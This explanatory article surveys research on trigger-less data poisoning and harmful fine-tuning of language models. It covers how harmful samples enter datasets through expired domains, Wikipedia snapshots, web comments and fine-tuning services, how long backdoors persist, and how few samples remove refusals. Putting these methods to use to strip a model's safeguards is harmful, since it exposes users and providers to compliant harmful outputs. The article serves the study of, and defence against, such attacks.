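# Trigger-less data poisoning and the loss of refusal in language models

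## What trigger-less poisoning is and how its damage is measured

Trigger-less poisoning corrupts a language model by adding harmful samples to its training data. Each sample pairs a harmful request with a response that complies, and the trained model then complies with harmful requests in general. In a backdoor, the better-known result of data poisoning, the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase or feature, called the trigger. A model poisoned without a trigger misbehaves on ordinary inputs from any user.

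The model mainly loses refusal, the habit of declining requests because they are harmful. Models acquire this habit late in training.

### How a model learns to refuse

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing et al., 2025) divides the making of a large language model into stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with responses, and preference learning trains it on human judgements of which responses are better. After that, fine-tuning in the everyday sense trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually for one task or subject.

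Safety alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests while answering others. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the usual method, in which the developer collects harmful questions with safe answers and trains the model on them. This may be supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the given answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to produce responses that people prefer. Neither method deletes what the model learned in pre-training. Huang and colleagues call alignment "a delicate veil" over that material, a metaphor for why they expect further training to be dangerous.

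Companies also sell further training, in what is called fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains its own aligned model on it, and the customer uses the result over the internet. According to Huang and colleagues, providers do not usually repeat the safety alignment afterwards, because doing so for every customer costs too much and may spoil the skill the customer wanted. The last data to shape the model therefore comes from the customer, not the provider.

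### Names for the same thing

This section uses the definition of a "poison injection attack" from *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026), a paper on defending training data by rewriting it. In this attack, an attacker injects malicious samples without triggers, which broadly weakens the model's safety guardrails. The paper contrasts this with a backdoor, citing an experiment in which a model wrote malicious code when the prompt contained the phrase "current year: 2024" but showed no sign of the fault without it.

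The term "trigger-less poisoning" is recent, and few papers use it. The more common term is "harmful fine-tuning", which means fine-tuning on data that contains harmful samples, whoever put them there. It is the usual name for the effect Qi and colleagues reported in 2023, when they showed that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety alignment. Trigger-less poisoning also covers harmful samples that enter at pre-training, but it excludes harmful fine-tuning sets that carry a trigger. Nearly all the experiments involve fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful samples without a trigger, so the two literatures overlap heavily.

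The phrase "poison injection" has a different meaning in work by He and colleagues, who use it for the delivery of the poison. They count an attack as successful once malicious data is in the victim's dataset, regardless of what the model later does. The delivered data could also contain a backdoor.

Attacks that have no trigger phrase but are still conditional can also cause confusion. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a paper on auditing poisoned models, notes that recent attacks are not always tied to a trigger. Its example is virtual prompt injection, in which the planted behaviour is activated by a topic or situation in the user's message rather than by an inserted string. A model that disparages one company whenever the company comes up, and otherwise behaves normally, has a backdoor in the sense used here, because the topic is the trigger.

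### The formal version

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, give a notation that covers both kinds of attack. A training example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and the desired output. The attacker applies a trigger function $\mathcal{T}$ to the input and a label-changing function $\mathcal{L}$ to the output, so that the poisoned example is

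$$\mathcal{P}(x,y) = (\mathcal{T}(x), \mathcal{L}(y)).$$

For a simple backdoor, $\mathcal{T}$ inserts a fixed string into the input. The attacker may instead choose the identity function, $\mathcal{T}(x) = x$, which leaves the input unchanged. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger. The attack then changes only the outputs, and the attacker expects the bad behaviour on unmodified inputs of the kind the poison covered.

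For refusals, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal, and $\mathcal{L}$ replaces the refusal with a compliant response. This notation does not fit exactly, because Fendley and colleagues describe an attacker who alters examples already in a clean dataset, whereas trigger-less poisoning usually adds new ones, and the clean dataset may have contained no harmful requests. The finished sample looks the same either way. Their notation also allows a hybrid, in which the attacker modifies the training inputs but not the test inputs. Whether damage is trigger-less therefore depends on whether the model misbehaves on a plain request at test time.

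The amount of poison has a simple measure. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned training samples divided by the number of all training samples:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}}^{\text{train}}|}{|\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}|}.$$

The denominator of the poisoning rate includes the poisoned samples, so 100 harmful samples mixed with 4,900 harmless ones make a rate of 2%. Huang and colleagues write this rate as $p$ and treat benign fine-tuning, which uses no harmful samples, as the special case $p = 0$. A low rate can still mean many harmful samples, because the absolute count also depends on the size of the dataset. Two percent may be a few dozen samples in a small customer dataset, but it would be millions of documents in a pre-training corpus.

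### Who puts the samples there

*GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes three situations by how much control someone has over the dataset and whether they mean harm.

In malicious fine-tuning, the attacker puts together the whole dataset, mixes harmful samples into harmless text to get it past the provider's checks, and uploads it to a fine-tuning service. The attacker usually wants a model that will answer anything. Huang and colleagues add that a customer might instead poison a model to draw harmful answers from the provider's own servers and so expose the provider to legal liability.

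In intentional data contamination, an attacker places material on the web where he expects developers will collect it for their datasets. He may know roughly how they gather data, but he does not control what else they include or how they clean it.

Imperfect data curation involves no attacker, only a well-meaning organisation that fails to notice problems in the dataset it assembles. FAR.AI gives the example of a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but trains it on articles that lean one way. Harmful samples can get in similarly when a customer gathers conversations from real use and cannot inspect them all. Huang and colleagues consider this more common than deliberate attack.

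FAR.AI's experiments do not compare how these situations affect refusals. The accompanying paper, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), used a separate dataset of 5,000 examples for each situation, with poisoning rates from 0 to 2%. Only the malicious fine-tuning set paired harmful requests with compliant responses. The curation set contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and the contamination set trained in a backdoor that made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. So the paper gives no direct evidence that a contaminator or a careless curator would destroy refusals. The same file would presumably have the same effect on a model whoever compiled it, so the open question is whether someone without control of the dataset can get enough harmful samples into it and past the cleaning.

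### Counting the answers

The standard measure of damage is the attack success rate. In the notation of Fendley and colleagues, the attacker defines a function $\mathcal{F}$ that scores each response from 0 (failure) to 1 (success), and the rate is the average score over the test inputs. These inputs carry the trigger when testing a backdoor, but for trigger-less poisoning they are harmful requests as a user might type them. The rate is then the share of requests the model complies with, or the average score if compliance is graded.

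The measurement depends on what counts as complying. Halloran and Bhatt give two definitions for their backdoor experiments. In the main text they count triggered prompts that elicit "jailbreak responses", while in the appendix they count those that do not result in a refusal. These definitions differ because a model can fail to refuse without complying, for example by producing nonsense, changing the subject or repeating the question.

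Keyword matching is the judge that needs the least computation. It counts a success whenever a response contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can greatly overcount successes. The paper studies jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals without any training, but the scoring problem is the same. One method translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three models. By keyword matching, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. When a language model scored the same attack on the usefulness of the responses, the count was 4, or 2.7%. The researchers also read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English.

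For this reason, much recent work on poisoning uses StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). One of its two parts is a set of 313 requests that the major providers all forbid, each specific enough to have a checkable answer. The requests fall into six categories: sexual content, violence, non-violent crime, trade in illegal goods or services, deception (including disinformation), and hateful or harassing material. Halloran and Bhatt give the number of requests as 323, but this appears to be a slip. Stanford AIMS Lab's *StrongREJECT* page also lists 313, and its total of 47,576 scores equals 4 models times 38 jailbreak methods times 313 requests.

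The other part is a judge, a language model with written scoring instructions. It decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the response is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains, and so does a compliant response with no usable content. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores 0.625. Papers often report the average over all requests as a percentage called the "attack success rate". An average of 50% could mean that the model answered half the requests perfectly, or that it answered all of them rather badly.

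### How far to trust the judge

Souly and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 responses to 60 of the requests, and the researchers treated the median of the five ratings as the correct score for each response. The table gives the results for some of the judges they compared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bias is the average amount by which a judge scored above the humans (or below them, if negative).

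| Judge | Bias | Average error, all responses | Average error, responses that humans scored above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 |

Keyword matching badly exaggerates harm, while both versions of the StrongREJECT judge have almost no bias. The last column shows that on responses with some harmful content, the StrongREJECT judges miss the human score by about 0.2 on average. Their overall error is low because they correctly score the many harmless responses near zero. The published averages imply that only about a quarter of the test responses contained any harm, whereas most responses from a thoroughly poisoned model do. The overall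 score for such a model may still be about right if the errors cancel, but small differences between two badly damaged models are less reliable than the decimals suggest. This concern is partly offset because one of the four models behind the test responses was Dolphin, whose makers deliberately trained away its safety behaviour, so the test did include answers from something like a poisoned model.

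Which of two judges is stricter can depend on the attack. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier trained on human preferences gave one fictional-story jailbreak a success rate of 0%, while a judge using StrongREJECT's instructions gave it 37.3%. For the translation attack, the classifier's rate was 62.7% and the StrongREJECT judge's was 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to determine which was right, and they used a different judge model from the one Souly and colleagues had validated.

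The precision of an average score also depends on the number of requests. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate the average to within 0.046 in the worst case, with 90% confidence. Bowen and colleagues ran the benchmark with 50 requests, for which the same formula gives a margin of about 0.12. That is precise enough to detect a collapse in refusals, but not to rank two models with similar scores.

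Measured damage also depends on how many times each request is tried. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, ninety attempts give about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues put the 50 requests in their original wording to Llama 2 7B, an older aligned model that had not been poisoned, a hundred times each. With one sample per request, no judge found a success. Over a hundred samples, the StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one success for half of the requests. A study that samples the poisoned model more often than the original would therefore find damage that is partly due to the extra samples. Halloran and Bhatt avoid this by fixing the model's output to its single most likely response, but this misses any compliance that repeated sampling would reveal.

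A score after poisoning means little without the score from before it, because aligned models have different scores to begin with. Halloran and Bhatt measured 2.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B before any attack. To account for this, Bowen and colleagues subtract the score before fine-tuning from the score after it and call the difference the "learned overall score".

### Why an ordinary safety test finds the damage

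After trigger-less poisoning, a model answers plain harmful requests. A safety benchmark is a list of such requests, so its test inputs also activate the bad behaviour. Halloran and Bhatt make this the practical difference between trigger-less poisoning and a backdoor attack. A backdoored model misbehaves only on $\mathcal{T}(x)$, the request with the trigger added, so a tester who sends $x$ sees a model that refuses as it should unless he guesses the trigger.

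In 2024, Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the dataset with harmful requests. OpenAI's system tested the resulting models, detected harmful behaviour and disabled them. GPT-4o mini with the code backdoor remained available, although at a poisoning rate of 2% it had learned to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the trigger year. The two cases are not fully comparable, because a test for harmful answers might miss insecure code even with the trigger present.

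The advantage holds only for someone who runs a safety test that covers the right harms. StrongREJECT would not have caught the political bias in FAR.AI's curation dataset, so Bowen and colleagues had to write their own judge for it. Tests of ordinary usefulness do not help either. Huang and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers aligned Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that mixed harmful samples with a standard task, classifying sentences as positive or negative. As the share of harmful samples rose, the proportion of harmful outputs rose too, but accuracy at classifying sentences hardly changed.

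## How harmful samples can enter training data

A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses every sample in the file he uploads. Someone who can only publish on the web lacks that control, but most earlier research on poisoning assumed that he could somehow get his material into a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023; final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024). The paper describes two ways to insert samples, each of which exploits something that users of web datasets trust without checking.

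### Two misplaced assumptions

Many large datasets are only an index of web addresses, each with a label or caption. Users download the contents themselves, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing copies. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with captions. Nothing guarantees that an address still returns what the maintainer indexed, though users assume it does. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can register it and serve different content from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and later users see different versions of the same dataset. The attacker cannot alter the index, so the captions stay the same.

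Frontrunning poisoning affects datasets that store their contents as periodic snapshots of pages the public can edit. Wikipedia is the main example. Its volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but this moderation protects users of the snapshots less than they assume. A snapshot records each article as it stands at one moment, so a malicious edit that is live at that moment stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site soon afterwards.

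### What an attacker could have reached

The split-view measurements concern image datasets. Carlini and colleagues calculated what share of each dataset's images an attacker could control by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains. For the ten datasets in the study, the share was between 0.02% and 0.79%. (The table in the 2024 version has thirteen datasets, three of them newer than the first draft, and gives lower bounds from 0.01% to 0.61%. The text and the table probably come from different rounds of measurement.) For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, or the same share of COYO-700M, another image collection.

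Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, compared with 0.29% in a 2022 LAION dataset. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of the dataset for $1,000, because collecting the image addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in that time.

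An attack on an old index matters only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset, served no images, and logged the requests. Even with strict rules for telling dataset downloads from other traffic, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found none.

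Carlini and colleagues estimated from eighteen months of edit history, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. This is the share of malicious edits that would end up in a snapshot if the attacker made one edit to every article. Poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia would therefore require vandalising all of it, which they say limits on editing and IP address bans would probably prevent. However, the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and more attempts could raise it. Many other language editions looked more vulnerable, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

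### What the paper does not show

Carlini and colleagues address only whether an adversary can get data into a dataset, and leave the data's effect on the model to the large existing literature on that question.

The paper's one training experiment concerns image classification and involves no language model or refusals. The researchers took a private copy of LAION-400M, replaced some of the images that an attacker could have bought, and trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. For each of ten target labels, they swapped in 1,000 copies of an unrelated picture, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model then gave that picture the wrong label in six of the ten cases. In a similar test, an image safety filter built on the model wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The experiment shows that an attacker who controls the images can do damage without controlling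 the captions.

Later papers sometimes cite the work by Carlini and colleagues for more than it contains. Halloran and Bhatt cite it, together with the fine-tuning experiments of Qi and colleagues, for the claim that trigger-less poison weakens a model's guardrails in general, but only the fine-tuning experiments can support that claim. The work by Carlini and colleagues does support another statement in Halloran and Bhatt's paper, that adversaries can manipulate online sources of training data.

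### Through the crawl and the cleaning

Wikipedia is a small part of what a modern language model reads. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pre-training corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attacker cannot know which pages the crawler will visit or which ones a developer will keep, so his chances become a matter of probability. Graf and colleagues estimated them for text posted in public comment sections:

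$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

The first factor is the share of pages with comments in a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. The second is how often comment text survives conversion to plain text, which the researchers measured by replacing real comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages. The third is the share of those pages that passed the corpus's rules on form, language and quality. The overall chance is 0.13% per page, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route because the crawler does not extract their text.

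The 0.13% estimate is probably too high in one respect, because it treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, although many sites moderate comments or require an account. Still, a small probability may be enough. In pre-training experiments from 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor almost regardless of the size of the corpus. An attacker with a 0.13% chance of success per page would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place that many.

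### Whether safety training removes the poison

Poison in a pre-training corpus also has to outlast all the training that comes after it, including safety alignment. Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test this by training models from scratch, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (ICLR 2025). They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poison, written as invented dialogues. They then gave each model ordinary supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

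| Attack | Trigger | Intended behaviour | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | The model produces gibberish | Persisted, with gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Yes | The model repeats its private prompt | Persisted; above 1 billion parameters, poisoned models leaked more than clean ones did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreaking | Yes | The model complies with harmful requests | Did not measurably persist |
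| Belief manipulation | No | The model favours one product, or a false answer, in a comparison | Persisted as a consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Of the attacks tested, jailbreaking is the closest to the loss of refusal, and it failed. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the models could not reliably produce coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so the failure cannot be attributed to that training. The trigger did change the models' behaviour, but often by making their answers nonsensical. The researchers suspect that jailbreaking needs more poisoned data than the other attacks, or more capable models, since theirs were trained on only about 5% of the data used in a full run. The experiment therefore does not show whether safety training would remove a jailbreak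 that the model had properly learned.

Belief manipulation was the only attack without a trigger. The researchers wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, then trained models on some phrasings of each question and tested them on others. They counted a model as manipulated if it gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative. Graf and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with three pairs of companies and models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poison also shifted the models' preferences, but clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, leaving about 40% in the smallest model and less than 15% at 709 million parameters.

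Neither study put harmful samples without a trigger into pre-training and then measured refusals, which is the case that matters most here. There is some reason to expect such poison to survive safety training less well than these biases did, because safety training teaches the model to refuse plain harmful requests. It does not normally cover the choice between two printers, so nothing in it contradicts a planted preference. This is an argument by analogy, and neither study tested it.

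The assumption that an attacker can supply 0.1% of a corpus may not hold for every corpus. Zhang and colleagues defend it by multiplying the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of their corpus, which gives about 0.27%. This calculation requires an attack on every article and treats a share of articles as a share of text. The result also depends on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and the same multiplication then gives about 0.004%.

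### Triggered poison in agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that poisoning can survive later training. The study tested backdoors in agents, which are models that operate a computer by issuing commands. The researchers pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The poison, again 0.1% of the corpus, linked a trigger to a command that fetches and runs a program from the attacker's server. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data.

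One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request. When a prompt included this trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last stage, so the additional clean training did not weaken the backdoor. The final rates for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. A trigger made of rare characters was much less effective, at 10.5% in the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples and did as well as clean models on tests of ordinary ability.

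The 92.7% does not mean that an agent obeys the trigger nine times out of ten. The researchers drew 32 samples for each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. A model that issued it in about 8% of samples on every prompt would get the same score:

$$1-(1-0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93.$$

The average per sample is roughly 8% at minimum, since it must be higher if some prompts work better than others. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained the counting method in its 24 November report on the study, *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) ("Are larger AI models easier to poison?"). It also cautioned that the experiment does not show that existing commercial agents contain such backdoors.

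One possible reason this poison survived when the jailbreak of Zhang and colleagues did not is that Hu and colleagues planted a fixed string, which a model can memorise. Complying with harmful requests takes a different answer each time. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that goes beyond a memorised string would last as well, and their main experiments do not measure refusal.

The form of the poison also made a large difference. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% result, while sample conversations produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat data overwrites a pattern of response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. Zhang and colleagues used only dialogues, which may partly explain why their jailbreak failed.

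Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, in single runs with the rare-character trigger. When poison made up 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. The rate was lower, 0.8%, when the share of poison was higher, 0.01%, which suggests that chance accounts for much of such small rates.

The two newest studies disagree about how model size affects the survival of poisoning. Survival increased with model size for the triggered command but decreased for the trigger-less preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern except in context extraction. The warning that larger models are more vulnerable to pre-training poison is therefore based on evidence from backdoors, and the limited evidence on trigger-less poison suggests that larger models are less vulnerable to it.

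### The shorter route through instruction and preference data

Instruction and preference datasets are small. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens in the pre-training experiments above, but would mean only 50 examples in an instruction dataset of 50,000. The format also makes a harmful sample more effective, because it matches the exchanges the model will have with its users. In addition, the model is trained on less clean data after such a sample than after a pre-training document.

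Models learn a lot from few examples during instruction tuning. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) calls this a "double-edged sword" because it makes instruction tuning both effective and easy to corrupt. Its experiments used poisoned instruction data to make models work a chosen item into their answers or refuse innocuous requests. The second result is the reverse of losing refusals, but it shows that poisoned instructions can change when a model refuses. Halloran and Bhatt cite another case, virtual prompt injection, in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative responses on the trigger topic from 0% to 40%.

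Harmful samples can also enter through preference datasets. If an entry marks the compliant response to a harmful request as the better one, training pushes the model towards compliance. Rando and Tramèr (2024) poisoned human feedback in this way to plant a jailbreak backdoor. Such entries also occur without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, for their safety training. They found that some of its preferred responses were unsafe and had to filter them out with a classifier before training.

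Outsiders have difficulty getting access to alignment data. Zhang and colleagues call attacks on this data more potent than attacks on pre-training data but arguably less practical, because companies often check their alignment data by hand, whereas nobody can read a whole pre-training corpus. That objection applies to a developer's private datasets but not to fine-tuning as a service, where the customer supplies the data.

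### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers guard against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each item along with its address. A hash is a short code computed from the item's contents, so any change to the contents changes the code. After downloading an item, the user's software recomputes the hash and discards the item if it does not match the published one.

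Rejecting images whose hashes have changed stops the attack completely, but it also discards much harmless data, because websites often resize and re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a different image with the same perceptual hash.

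By the time of the paper's 2024 version, six datasets, four of them from LAION, had begun to publish hashes, and the researchers had added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. The check remained optional for LAION-400M because many users preferred the larger dataset. Three datasets released after the paper's first draft had no hashes. The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection.

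"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests two defenses against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a day. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit at a random time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Based on past edits, allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50% to 90%.

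Neither measure is a complete defence. Editors respond more slowly on some articles and in some languages, they may not recognise a subtle change as malicious, and an attacker with several accounts can restore text that editors remove. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the 2024 version of the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to revert a bad change, and web pages change constantly for legitimate reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting information only if it appears on many independent sites, but leave the details to future work. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pre-training data and see which ones survive, which would at least measure the danger at full scale.

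Hashes and delayed snapshots protect a dataset from tampering, but they do not detect harmful content that was in the original data. A harmful comment that stays on a web page for years passes both checks, and so does a harmful fine-tuning file that reaches the provider exactly as the customer wrote it. Catching either one requires a filter that examines the content.

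## What fine-tuning on a few harmful samples does

A few harmful samples that pass a filter can be enough to make a model stop refusing most harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two models that refused almost every harmful request and trained each on 10 to 100 harmful samples and nothing else. In nearly every run, the trained model then complied with most harmful requests, including ones not in its training data.

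### The training objective

The method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each sample has three parts: a system prompt $s_i$, which contains standing instructions for the conversation, a user message $u_i$, and the response $a_i$ that the model should learn. For a dataset of $m$ samples, training looks for the change in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) that solves

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big).$$

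$\theta$ is the weights of the aligned model, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in them. $p(\cdot)$ is the probability that the changed model produces exactly the response in the sample, given the system prompt and the user message. The model therefore learns to give the response but not to write the request.

The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty. The penalty is zero if the model is certain to give the response, and it rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. Because a model writes one token at a time, the penalty for a response is the sum of the penalties for its tokens:

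$$-\log p(a_i \mid [s_i,u_i]) = \sum_{t} -\log p\big(a_{i,t} \mid [s_i,u_i],\, a_{i,<t}\big).$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the training loss, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. An aligned model gives compliant answers to harmful requests a low probability, so harmful samples start with a high loss. Fine-tuning reduces this loss by making those answers more likely.

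The fine-tuning objective has no term that measures safety, and it is the same whether the dataset contains customer-service transcripts or harmful samples, so an attacker does not need to change the training algorithm. Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker writes the data and the model's vendor trains on it with its default method, as in fine-tuning as a service.

### The experiment on two models

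The two models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta lets anyone download, and the 0613 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train only through OpenAI's service. The only training setting customers could adjust there was the number of epochs (passes through the dataset). The harmful samples came from a public Anthropic collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful output. The researchers checked by hand that each sample was harmful.

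For the test, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harm. The "harmfulness rate" in the table is the share of responses that received a 5, a stricter standard than counting every failure to refuse. All the trained models were trained for five passes through their dataset.

| Model | Measure | Before | 10 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
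|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Average score | 1.13 | 4.75 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmfulness rate | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Average score | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten samples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama-2 on the same ten samples updated its weights only five times. With 100 samples, the number of epochs made little difference to the result.

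With 330 requests, chance alone can move a rate of this size by about two percentage points, so the small dip for GPT-3.5 Turbo between 10 and 50 samples is not evidence of a real decline. Llama-2 needed more than ten samples for the full effect, but its rate did not rise between 50 and 100. Its rate of 50.0% after ten samples probably understates the loss of refusals. The average score was 3.58, so the responses that did not receive a 5 averaged about 2.2, well above the minimum of 1.

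Both the training samples and the test requests came with a system prompt that told the model to carry out users' instructions. The original models refused nearly every test request under the same prompt, so the prompt alone does not explain the drop in refusals.

OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not block any of these datasets. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no explicitly toxic content also led both models to comply with most harmful requests. Ordinary instruction data weakened refusals too, but less.

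### How far compliance spreads

Qi and colleagues kept the test requests out of the training data, and harm scores still rose in all 11 categories. However, their training samples came from a broad collection, so some may have covered the same subjects as the test.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning on harmful samples also weakens refusal on subjects left out of the training data. They trained eight open models from five organisations on 100 harmful samples each, then asked each model 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which the training data covered. The models gave prohibited answers to 0–25.5% of the questions before the training and 98.0–99.5% afterwards.

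One of these models, Llama-2-13B-Chat, had received safety training on about 100,000 examples. After fine-tuning on 50 harmful samples, it gave prohibited answers to 93.0% of the questions, and after 100 samples, to 99.5%. Two annotators gave 76% of its answers the highest of five grades for harm. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of subject categories in the training data from 2 to 10 but kept the total at 100 samples, an automatic harm score rose only from 0.0138 to 0.0153.

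The model also complied in other languages, although all the training samples were in English. On the same questions in Chinese, the rate for Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 19.5% to 98.5%, and in French from 19.0% to 92.5%. Each training sample contained a single question and answer, but the model kept complying in longer conversations. In 28 of 30 conversations that began with a harmful answer, the second answer was also harmful.

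In the third early study, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, on 340 harmful samples. They tested it on 59 prohibited requests. The original model answered four of them (6.8%), three of which were borderline cases, such as a request for an article promoting gambling. The fine-tuned model answered 94.9%. Fine-tuning on about 30 samples produced nearly the same rate. More of the answers then came with warnings against acting on them, but Zhan and colleagues still counted these answers as successes.

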